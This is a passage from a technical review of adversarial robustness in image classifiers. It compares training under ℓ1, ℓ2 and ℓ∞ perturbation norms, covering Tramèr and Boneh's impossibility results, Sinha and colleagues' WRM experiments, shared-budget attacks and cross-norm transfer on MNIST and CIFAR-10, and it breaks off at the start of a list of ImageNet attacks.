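ℓ∞ training need not go all the way to (2, 0, 0, 0), because the training algorithm has a bias of its own. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied linear classifiers on data that some classifier can separate even under attack. They proved that adversarial training by gradient descent, with very small steps and an exponential loss, approaches the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that give every attacked training input a margin of at least 1. The attacker's norm determines the margins, but gradient descent still favours weights with a small Euclidean length.

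Their theorem gives the exact relative weights for a classifier that uses the same four features. Suppose the training input closest to the boundary is (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Without an attacker, each small feature receives a third of the first feature's weight. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, it receives a sixth. Once the radius reaches ⅓, the attacker can cancel the small features in this input completely, and their weights fall to zero. A smaller radius therefore only partly shifts the model's reliance onto the first feature.

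Other algorithms have other biases. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, favours weights with a small ℓ1 norm. In Tsilivis and co-authors' simulations, it generalized about as well as gradient descent without an attack, and better under ℓ∞ attacks. In their experiments with image networks, the choice of algorithm affected robustness more as the perturbations grew.

Tsilivis and co-authors showed that the best choice of regularization also depends on the data, so keeping the ℓ1 norm of the weights small is not always best against ℓ∞ attacks. They derived bounds on the error of classifiers trained on labels from a robust linear rule. They then compared ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization for rules and inputs that were sparse (with few non-zero entries) or dense.

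| | Sparse inputs | Dense inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rule | Similar for weak attacks, ℓ1 better for strong ones | ℓ1 better |
| Dense rule | ℓ2 better | Similar |

If many features matter but few are active in any one input, ℓ2 regularization has the better bound even against ℓ∞ attacks. A better upper bound does not guarantee better performance, although the paper's simulations show the same pattern.

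*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derived exact errors instead of bounds by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian and that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of features. When a penalty on the sum of |wᵢ|^r was added to ℓ∞ adversarial training, the best exponent r was 2 without an attack and moved smoothly towards 1 as the attack became stronger. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the theory.

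The advantage of r = 1 was greatest when examples were scarce. It came from a lower boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before an attack but not after it. For attackers who can move inputs more easily in some directions than in others, penalizing the weights with the corresponding dual norm again gave the best robustness.

Relying on a few features exposes a model to ℓ1 attacks, but it can also improve ordinary accuracy when only a few features matter. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024), the outcome depends on s of the d features, plus noise with variance σ². With enough data, an adaptive form of ℓ∞ training estimates the weights with a total variance proportional to σ²s, compared with σ²d for ordinary least squares. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, that is a hundredfold reduction. The result requires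 the radius to shrink faster than 1/√n but more slowly than 1/n as the sample size n grows. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) also reports statistical benefits from ℓ∞ training under sparsity assumptions.

### A task with no classifier robust to both attacks

So far, the norm has decided which of several equally accurate models training selects. Tramèr and Boneh went further and described a task on which no classifier, linear or not, can do well against both an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attacker. They took the data model from earlier work by Tsipras and co-authors. With one choice of its parameters, it generates an input as follows:

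- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One strong feature, x₀, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0.02y and variance 1.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right 97.7% of the time.

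Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker has a radius of 0.04. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy. The same attack moves the mean of every weak feature from 0.02y to −0.02y. The mean of their sum becomes −200y, and the weak-feature classifier's accuracy falls to 2.3%.

An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 has the opposite effect. It can reverse the sign of the strong feature by changing it by slightly more than 1, so the strong-feature classifier fails on every input. But it can shift the sum of the weak features by only 2, from a mean of 200 to 198, so the weak-feature classifier is still 97.6% accurate.

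Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem. The most accurate classifier on unaltered data weights each feature by the strength of its evidence, and its score is 2.94·sign(x₀) plus 0.04 times the sum of the weak features.

| Classifier | Unaltered data | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
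| Best combination | 99.2% | 9.8% | 89.5% | 49.7% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

None of the classifiers averages more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 proves that no classifier for this task can. In a two-class task, they call two attacks mutually exclusive perturbations when no model's average error across them is below one half.

The proof shows that the two attacks can give inputs with opposite labels the same distribution. When the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points to +1 but the weak ones point to −1. When the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, the altered input has exactly the same distribution as the first, so no classifier can tell the two cases apart.

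Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 on these inputs, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 when the strong feature points to −1 and the weak ones to +1. Its accuracy is (1 + a − b)/2 under the ℓ∞ attack and (1 + b − a)/2 under the ℓ1 attack. These accuracies add up to 1, and the best attacks within the same radii cannot raise this sum.

Tramèr and Boneh extended the argument to other pairs of dual norms, one below ℓ2 and one above it. Under ℓ2 itself, which features are safer to use depends on the radius. Shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 takes an ℓ2 perturbation of length 4, and reversing the strong feature takes one of length 2, so neither kind of feature can be altered with a very small perturbation. At ℓ2 radius 0.9, the strong-feature classifier keeps 95% accuracy and the weak-feature classifier 86%. At radius 1.5, they have 0% and 69%.

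### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

The conflict extends beyond norms to small rotations and shifts of an image, which Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 covers. The data model is almost the same, but the features form a grid and the strong feature follows a normal distribution with mean y. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so moving them around achieves nothing. The attacker can only move the strong feature, to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give a 7 by 7 square, so N = 49.

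A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring the N positions and using the remaining weak features, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse those features. A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attacker but depends on that feature's position. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

The main step of the proof is to move the strong feature to a random one of the N positions. It is then hard to detect among so many noisy features, so the input looks nearly the same whether the strong feature pointed to +1 or −1. This lets the attacker turn an input of one kind into one very close to the other kind. The rest of the argument follows Theorem 1.

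The bound is useful even for small images. With N = 49, at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d (the mean size of a weak feature), Tramèr and Boneh described one classifier with less than 10% error under the ℓ∞ attack and a different one with less than 10% under the spatial attack. By their numerical estimate, every single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two. (They also considered attackers who mix perturbation types.)

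### Two spheres, and a gap in the argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, looked for a conflict between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. In their example, one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. If the radii are 1 and 3, the best decision boundary under ℓ2 is the sphere of radius 2, which is at distance 1 from each class.

The paper defines the best ℓ∞ boundary in the same way, as the points equally far from both classes when distance means the largest change to any one coordinate. One such point is the centre of a cube that sits on top of the inner sphere and whose upper corners touch the outer sphere. This point is 0.87 above the inner sphere in three dimensions, 0.26 in 100 dimensions and 0.03 in 10,000, because the corners of a cube of fixed width get farther from its centre as dimensions are added. An ℓ2 attacker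 can cross the boundary there with a perturbation of that length, whereas crossing the best ℓ2 boundary always takes a perturbation of length at least 1.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms". They used this to dispute a claim that ℓ∞ training overfits to the ℓ∞ norm. In their view, a network that resists ℓ∞ attacks but not ℓ2 attacks has learned the right boundary for its training.

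The example does not prove that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness conflict. Under ℓ∞, the two spheres are closest along the diagonals, where all coordinates are equal. In 100 dimensions, each coordinate there is 0.1 on the inner sphere and 0.3 on the outer one, so no boundary can guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of more than 0.1 for every input. The sphere of radius 2 achieves that radius, and it also has the best possible ℓ2 radius of 1. On this data set, training for the constructed ℓ∞ boundary would reduce ℓ2 robustness without increasing the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius, which is still a reason to choose the training norm carefully.

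### From artificial data to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh's theorems establish a conflict only for their data and at particular radii. In the worked example, reducing the ℓ1 radius from 2 to 0.9 removes the conflict, because the attacker can no longer reverse the strong feature. The strong-feature classifier then keeps 95% accuracy under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distributions are much simpler than real data.

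Their proof also assumes that the attackers can turn inputs from different classes into the same input, which is unlikely for photographs at the usual radii. Suppose an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 on one CIFAR-10 image and an ℓ1 attack of radius 12 on another produced the same picture. The originals could then differ by up to eight levels in every value, but any differences beyond that could total at most 12, the equivalent of switching 12 of the 3,072 values from minimum to maximum. Pictures of different objects are rarely that similar. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) cites earlier evidence that natural images are well separated, and other work in which low-dimensional structure in the data eased the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

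So there is probably a classifier that resists both attacks on almost all such images, but training may not find it. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that current models learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the weak features in their analysis. If so, the features that networks learn could create the same conflict, even though the images don't require it.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, offer a way to separate these two sources of vulnerability. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the score that determines the true label. Suppose the true score is w⋆·x and the model has weights ŵ. A consistent attack of ℓp radius ε exists when

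ε × min over ν of ‖ŵ − νw⋆‖q ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The minimum measures, in the dual norm, how far the model's weights are from the nearest multiple of the true weights. A perfectly aligned model has no consistent attacks under any norm. For a randomly misaligned model with Gaussian inputs, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches 1 as the number of features grows, for every ℓp norm with p above 1. Better learning can remove this kind of vulnerability without a trade-off between norms, but it would not help in Tramèr and Boneh's task, where the attacks alter the evidence for the label.

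*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compared 30 image defences over a wide range of perturbation radii and found that robustness across norms did not follow directly from the norm used in training. The radius also had a large effect on how the defences ranked. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of them moved by at least five places as it varied.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) comes closer to testing the linear theory. It measures the smallest cap on the change to any single input value at which an ℓ1 attack keeps at least 95% of its success. APGD, a strong gradient attack, met this standard with a cap of 32/255 against a network trained for ℓ1 robustness, but only without a cap against ℓ∞-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. That fits the linear prediction, since ℓ∞ training should protect a model from small changes everywhere and leave it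 exposed to large changes in a few places. But SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack, met the standard against ℓ∞-trained networks with caps of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet. How much an ℓ1 attacker has to concentrate changes therefore depends on the network, the data and the attack algorithm, as well as on the training norm.

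## The MNIST test of squared Euclidean training

Sinha and colleagues tested WRM mainly on MNIST, comparing it with models trained under hard ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. WRM did well against small attacks, but the ℓ∞-trained models were more robust against large ones. The experiments are weaker evidence about the choice of norm, because WRM and ℓ∞ training also differed in the training attacker's strength and in how it could divide its budget.

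### The models and the attacks

The network has three convolutional layers, with filters of 8 by 8, 6 by 6 and 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer. It uses ELU activations because the concavity guarantee requires a smooth loss. Sinha and colleagues first compared ELUs with ReLUs on artificial points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside it. WRM learned a symmetric boundary with ELUs and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

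They trained the MNIST network in five ways:

- ordinary training, without an attacker
- FGM, which takes a single step along the gradient
- IFGM, which repeats that step
- PGM, their name for training with the projected gradient attack
- WRM, with a price of γ = 0.04 × 9.21, or about 0.37, where 9.21 is the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image

The three iterative methods took 15 steps per image in both training and the later attacks. All five models classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly, so only their performance under attack could distinguish them.

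The main test used projected gradient attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and measured how the error rate rose with the attack radius. FGM and IFGM attacks gave the same trends. The plots show each radius as a fraction of the average image norm, which is 9.21 under ℓ2 and 1.00 under ℓ∞. At a fraction of 0.1, the ℓ2 attacker can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.92, and the ℓ∞ attacker by up to 2.8. Attacks at the same position on the two plots are therefore not equally strong.

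### Matching the training budgets

WRM has a price and its rivals have a radius, so a fair comparison needs a way to convert one into the other. Sinha and colleagues trained WRM first and then measured how far its attacker moved the training images from x to x̂. For the rivals trained under ℓ2, they set the radius by

ε² = average of ‖x̂ − x‖₂².

If WRM's attacker moved half the images by a distance of 1 and the other half by 3, the mean squared distance would be 5, and each rival's attacker could move every image by the square root of 5, about 2.24. The total squared budget is the same, but only WRM's attacker can use more of it on images where the loss is steepest. WRM therefore trains against an attacker at least as strong as its rivals' attackers.

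The timing of the radius measurement may add to this advantage. WRM's attacker moves an image by roughly g/(2γ), so its perturbations shrink as training makes the loss flatter. The rivals train throughout with a fixed radius measured on the finished WRM model, whereas WRM's attacker may have moved images farther earlier in training.

The ℓ∞ rivals' radius was the average size of the largest change that WRM's attacker made to any one pixel. WRM's attacker makes a change that large only to the most influential pixel in an image, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by the full radius. Suppose again that one of 784 pixels has a gradient of 10 and the rest have a gradient of 1. A WRM perturbation of length 1 changes the influential pixel by 0.34 and each of the others by 0.034. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.34 can make a perturbation of length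 9.4 and raise the loss about nine times as much. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that this rule makes the ℓ∞ radius relatively large.

The two rules therefore give WRM a stronger training attacker than its ℓ2 rivals face but a weaker one than its ℓ∞ rivals face, so they favour different sides in the two comparisons.

### Small and large budgets

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiments with the penalty halved to γ = 0.02 × 9.21, which doubles the attacker's perturbation for a given gradient. The results depended on the perturbation budget and on the norm used by the competing training methods.

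| Training budget | Rivals' norm | Result for WRM |
|---|---|---|
| Small | ℓ2 | More robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks |
| Small | ℓ∞ | About equal |
| Large | ℓ2 | Less distinct from the rivals |
| Large | ℓ∞ | Better on unaltered images and against small attacks under both norms, worse against large attacks, especially ℓ∞ ones |

At the small budget, every form of adversarial training under ℓ2 also beat ordinary training against ℓ∞ attacks. This is direct evidence that some robustness carries over from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, at least on MNIST.

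WRM's advantage was clearest at the small budget, where the attacker's problem was concave for nearly all the training images. Sinha and colleagues also trained WRM with several different penalties on perturbation size and attacked every model with the same WRM attacker. Lowering the penalty made the models more robust, but the gains shrank as the penalty fell.

A difference in training strength alone could produce the results in the last row of the table. Training against larger perturbations often makes a model somewhat less accurate on unaltered images but more robust to large attacks. The matching rule gave the ℓ∞ models a stronger attacker during training, so their advantage against large attacks need not come from the ℓ∞ norm.

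### Separating the norm from the penalty

WRM's advantage over the other ℓ2-trained methods can't come from the norm, because WRM used ℓ2 too. More likely causes are the penalty on distance, which lets the attacker divide a total amount of perturbation among images, and the stronger attacker used in WRM's training.

At the small budget, WRM beat the rival models trained under ℓ2 but only matched those trained under ℓ∞. Together, these results suggest that a hard ℓ∞ limit worked better than a hard ℓ2 limit, even against ℓ2 attacks. Because the ℓ∞ models were trained with a larger radius, this does not count against training under ℓ2.

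Sinha and colleagues also trained a version of WRM with a penalty on squared ℓ∞ distance, using the proximal algorithm that caps the largest changes. They compared it with models trained under hard ℓ∞ limits and found trends similar to those for Euclidean WRM. This comparison avoided the earlier mismatch between norms because all the models used the ℓ∞ norm, and the radius of the hard limits was the root mean square of the largest pixel changes. WRM's strength against small attacks and weakness against large ones therefore probably have more to do with the penalty on distance than with the Euclidean norm.

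A cleaner test of the norm would train both versions of WRM across a range of perturbation penalties and compare pairs with the same accuracy on unaltered images. The paper plots each version only against models trained with hard limits on perturbation size.

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, nevertheless chose the paper by Sinha and colleagues for an oral presentation in 2018.

### How demanding the attacks were

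A fifteen-step attack is short, and the reported error rates are only lower bounds on what a stronger attack could cause. This matters especially for WRM because Sinha and colleagues attribute its robustness partly to smaller gradients near the original images. Small gradients can mean that the loss is flat over the whole neighbourhood, but they can also indicate gradient masking. Longer attacks from several starting points would help distinguish these cases.

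To measure how stable the five models were, Sinha and colleagues ran WRM's attack on each with the same penalty γ on squared distance and recorded the average squared distance it moved the test images. The distances differed by orders of magnitude, and WRM had the smallest. The gradients differ less than this suggests. When γ is large, the attack moves an image by about g/(2γ), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The squared distance is then about ‖g‖₂²/(4γ²), so a model with gradients ten times as large has a squared distance a hundred times as large. The measure also uses the same kind of attack that WRM had trained against.

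The paper gives some visual evidence that WRM learned sensible features. The attacker altered a handwritten 8 until each model misclassified it. The IFGM model classified its altered image as a 2, the PGM model as a 0, and the other three models as a 3. The altered digits that fooled WRM usually looked to people like the digit it predicted, which was less consistently true of the other models. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of examples.

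MNIST is also an easy data set, on which five quite different training methods all reached 99% accuracy. A method that does well on MNIST can lose its advantage on colour photographs.

### A test with changed physics

Sinha and colleagues also applied WRM to a reinforcement-learning task in which an agent must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. During training, an attacker altered the state that followed each push to lower the agent's expected reward, subject to a penalty on the size of the alteration. The researchers then tested the agent in simulations that changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of two, or gravity by a factor of five. Each episode ended after 400 steps, or earlier if the pole fell too far or the cart moved too far from its starting point.

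| Environment | Ordinary agent (average steps) | Robust agent (average steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents reached 400 steps with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. The robust agent also learned faster in the original environment, perhaps because the altered states made it explore more.

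These gains are large, and the test conditions differed from the training attack. But the only comparison was with an ordinary agent. Sinha and colleagues left out FGM and similar methods because the size of WRM's perturbations changed with the agent's behaviour, so there was no well-defined radius to use for those methods. The experiment therefore supports training with an attacker, but provides no evidence about which norm that attacker should use.

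### Later tests on CIFAR-10

WRM's advantage over ℓ2 rivals did not appear in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, where the method most like WRM did slightly worse than training with a hard ℓ2 limit. But they used AutoAttack, which limits the perturbation to each image separately, so they did not test the budget shared across images that WRM trains against.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, argued that papers often used a shared budget to motivate their training methods but evaluated their models with a separate limit on each input. This is true of the main MNIST comparison, although Sinha and colleagues used WRM's own attack in some supporting tests.

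Bai and colleagues built an attack that shares a budget across the whole test set. Under ℓ2, each step moves an image by αg/Υ, where α is the step size, g is the image's gradient, and Υ is the root mean square length of the gradients over all the images. The attack divides the budget as WRM does, but the attacker sets the total in advance. After each step, a projection brings the altered images as a group back within the budget.

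The table gives the average accuracy of leading RobustBench networks under AutoAttack, with a separate limit on each image, and under the new attack, with a shared budget of the same size.

| Norm and budget | Separate limits | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Sharing the budget lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points with the norm unchanged, so sharing alone can make a large difference. The MNIST comparison between WRM and the ℓ∞ methods changed both the norm and whether the budget was shared, and therefore does not separate their effects.

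The new attack needed a loss that ignores images the network already misclassifies, so that the attacker doesn't use the shared budget on them. With a standard loss that doesn't ignore these images, the networks kept about 79% accuracy under both norms, which would have made the shared-budget attack look weaker than the ordinary one.

After the 2023 tests of existing networks, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) studied training in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They objected to WRM's fixed penalty because nothing guarantees that a given penalty is close to optimal for the designer's intended budget. Instead, they fixed a shared ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and trained five RobustBench networks for up to 20 more epochs on the CIFAR-10 training images.

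Accuracy under the shared-budget attack rose by 1 to 10 points across all five networks. Under separate limits, it rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks originally trained without extra data and fell by 1 to 3 points for the other three. All five lost 1 to 4 points on unaltered images. Bai and colleagues compared each network with its own earlier state, not with one given the same amount of extra training under separate limits, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can become more robust to shared-budget attacks while its training norm stays at ℓ∞.

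## Experiments that train under one norm and attack under another

The MNIST test of WRM could not isolate the effect of the norm. Other experiments have come closer by training models with a hard limit on the perturbation of each input under one norm, then attacking them under several. Models trained under ℓ∞ usually have little robustness to ℓ1 attacks. On photographs, models trained under ℓ2 or ℓ1 keep more of their robustness when the attacker changes norm. The size of the difference depends on the radii, and on MNIST the usual attacks failed to reveal most of it.

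### Early tests on MNIST

*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) compared MNIST networks trained under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. All three were slightly more accurate on unaltered digits than an ordinary network, which scored 99.09%. On one set of adversarial images made to fool the ordinary network, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 79.96%, the ℓ2-trained network 76.55% and the ℓ1-trained network 33.83%. Attacks designed against each of the three networks might have produced a different ranking.

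Mądry and colleagues later trained an MNIST network under ℓ∞ with a radius of 0.3, and it kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. Their group invited others to fool the network without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

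c·f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The term f(x′) decreases as the wrong class's score rises relative to the others, until that class leads by a chosen margin. The constant c sets the weight of f(x′) relative to the size of the change. If β is zero, this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. The squared term barely penalizes very small changes, so on its own it lets the attack alter many pixels slightly. The ℓ1 term penalizes every unit of change equally, which removes small changes that do little to lower f(x′).

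Sharma and Chen attacked the robust network indirectly. They made images that fooled three ordinary networks with the same architecture, then tested whether those images also fooled the robust one. Images made with a larger margin fooled it more often but required larger changes. The table gives results for 1,000 test digits, counting any wrong answer as a success. The sizes of the changes are averaged over the successful images.

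| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net, margin 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, margin 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, radius 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

The PGD and elastic-net attacks have the same ℓ∞ size, but PGD made fourteen times as much total change. Sharma and Chen printed examples of both, and the elastic-net digits are much cleaner. They concluded that ℓ∞ alone is a poor measure of how distorted an image looks.

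These perturbations are still large, since an attack of ℓ2 size 4.2 changes the average MNIST image by almost half the image's own ℓ2 norm. Sharma and Chen judged the distortion by eye and set no limit on its ℓ1 or ℓ2 size. Their result shows that the network is not protected against large changes to a few pixels, but it does not show how the network performs at a fixed, smaller ℓ1 radius.

They also tried to extend the protection by retraining the network with a larger ℓ∞ radius. At a radius of 0.3, it kept 91.14% accuracy under attack. At 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35% with or without an attack, the same as labelling every test digit as a 1. From 0.5 upwards, no classifier can do better than a constant answer, because the attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey. At 0.4, however, blank pixels can rise only to 0.4 and full ink can fall only to 0.6, so most digits remain readable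 and the collapse was a failure of training. A larger ℓ∞ radius was therefore not a practical defence against attacks that change single pixels by 0.8 or more.

### How ℓ∞ training on MNIST hid its weaknesses

Tramèr and Boneh trained one MNIST network under each of three norms and attacked each network under all three, with radii fixed at 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. They ran several attacks per norm on 1,000 test digits and counted a digit as correct only if the network withstood all of the attacks.

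| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |

The ℓ∞-trained network did about as badly as the ordinary one under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Training under ℓ2 gave substantial protection against ℓ1 attacks, and vice versa, but neither helped against ℓ∞ attacks. This is partly because an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 0.3 can have an ℓ2 length of 8.4 and an ℓ1 length of 235, far larger than the perturbations used to train the ℓ2 and ℓ1 networks. Training under ℓ2 did improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks with the smaller budgets that Sinha and colleagues used.

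The results for individual attacks are more surprising.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD | Yes | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | Yes | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary attack, ℓ2 | No | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| SLIDE, ℓ1 | Yes | 13.0% | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| Pointwise attack, ℓ1 | No | 72.1% | 15.0% | 89.7% |

The boundary attack shows that ℓ∞ training is not the best defence against ℓ2 attacks, although the first two attacks alone would suggest that it is better even than ℓ2 training. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified, so it needs only the network's predicted labels.

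Attacks that use gradients have more information than gradient-free attacks and usually do more damage, as they did against the ordinary and ℓ2-trained networks. But gradient-free attacks did more damage against the ℓ∞-trained network, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced the pointwise attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Tramèr and Boneh credit them with observing the same reversal earlier, on the network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues also proposed a different kind of classifier, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the input. They reported state-of-the-art robustness under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but Tramèr and Boneh point out that each model was highly robust to either ℓ∞ or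 ℓ2 attacks, not both.

#### The threshold filters

Tramèr and Boneh found the cause of the masking in the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters have very small weights. The three exceptions each have a single large weight, so each responds to one pixel at a time. If the pixel has value x, the response is

α·max(0, x − 0.3) or α·max(0, x − 0.7),

where α is a positive constant. These filters ignore any pixel value below their threshold.

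Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (blank) or 1 (ink). An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel only to 0.3, and both filters still give zero. The attacker can lower an ink pixel only to 0.7, where the first filter still gives 0.4α. The strong filters therefore still separate ink from blank pixels, and the attacker can influence the network only through the weak ones.

An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 10 can turn ten blank pixels completely into ink. Each change raises the first filter's response from zero to 0.7α, which can easily alter the answer. But a gradient attack cannot find the right pixels, because the filter's slope is zero from x = 0 until x passes 0.3. The attack instead follows the gradient from the weak filters and uses its budget on the wrong pixels.

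Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two digits and found the steps that this explanation predicts. For both digits, the gradient-free attack had succeeded in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD explored.

The filters do not seem to interfere with ℓ∞ PGD in the same way, because no pixel can cross a threshold within the ℓ∞ ball and the loss there is smooth. The network kept 98.5% accuracy under a gradient-free ℓ∞ attack, compared with 91.1% under PGD. Its ℓ∞ robustness therefore appears genuine. Tramèr and Boneh thought it unfair to call the network overfitted, because it does exactly what it was trained to do.

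The ℓ2-trained network could have learned the same filters as the ℓ∞-trained network. They would have reduced its training loss, since the ℓ∞-trained network resisted ℓ2 PGD better. Training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss but much better robustness to other attacks. The training objective does not guarantee this outcome, so models trained under ℓ1 or ℓ2 also need testing with gradient-free attacks.

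### The asymmetry on CIFAR-10

Threshold filters suit MNIST because its pixels are almost all black or white. Colour photographs have many intermediate shades, and Tramèr and Boneh's results on CIFAR-10 show no sign of the gradient masking seen on MNIST. Gradient attacks under ℓ1 reduced their ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy much more than the pointwise attack, which left it at 52.7%. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1.

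| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |

(The average that Tramèr and Boneh report for the ℓ∞-trained network implies about 19% under ℓ1 instead of 16.4%, so one of their figures is slightly off.)

Training under ℓ1 instead of ℓ∞ lowered robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks by 17.6 points and raised it against ℓ1 attacks by almost 50. A designer who doesn't know which of these attacks to expect would do better with ℓ1 training at these radii.

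Other radii could change that choice. If the ℓ1 radius were 4/255, the ℓ1 ball would lie inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the ℓ∞-trained network would have at least 71.0% accuracy against both attacks. At a radius of 7.8, the ℓ1 attacker can move seven values across their full range, while the ℓ∞ attacker used in training could move each value by at most 4/255 of its range.

In the other direction, an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius 4/255 can have an ℓ1 length of about 48, which is six times the ℓ1 training radius. On MNIST the ratio was more than 23, and the ℓ1-trained network had no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. The difference between the two data sets may therefore be due as much to the radii as to the images. Both ℓ1 accuracies may also be too high, because of the flaw that Croce and Hein later found in ℓ1 attacks of this period.

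Robustness can fail to transfer between attacks even within one norm. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against the ℓ1 attack SLIDE, with a fixed fraction of the input values changed per step, the network overfitted to that attack and did not become robust to ℓ1 attacks in general. They solved the problem by drawing the fraction at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%.

ℓ∞ training protects less well against small rotations and shifts. Tramèr and Boneh rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, choosing the worst combination for each image. Their ℓ∞-trained networks kept about 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as ordinary networks. Networks trained on rotations and shifts resisted them well but had 0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on both data sets.

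### Larger images and a range of attack sizes

A test at one radius per norm leaves open whether another radius would reverse the result. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, dealt with this by training and testing over a range of sizes. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and full-resolution photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet. The tests comprised 32 attacks of five types:

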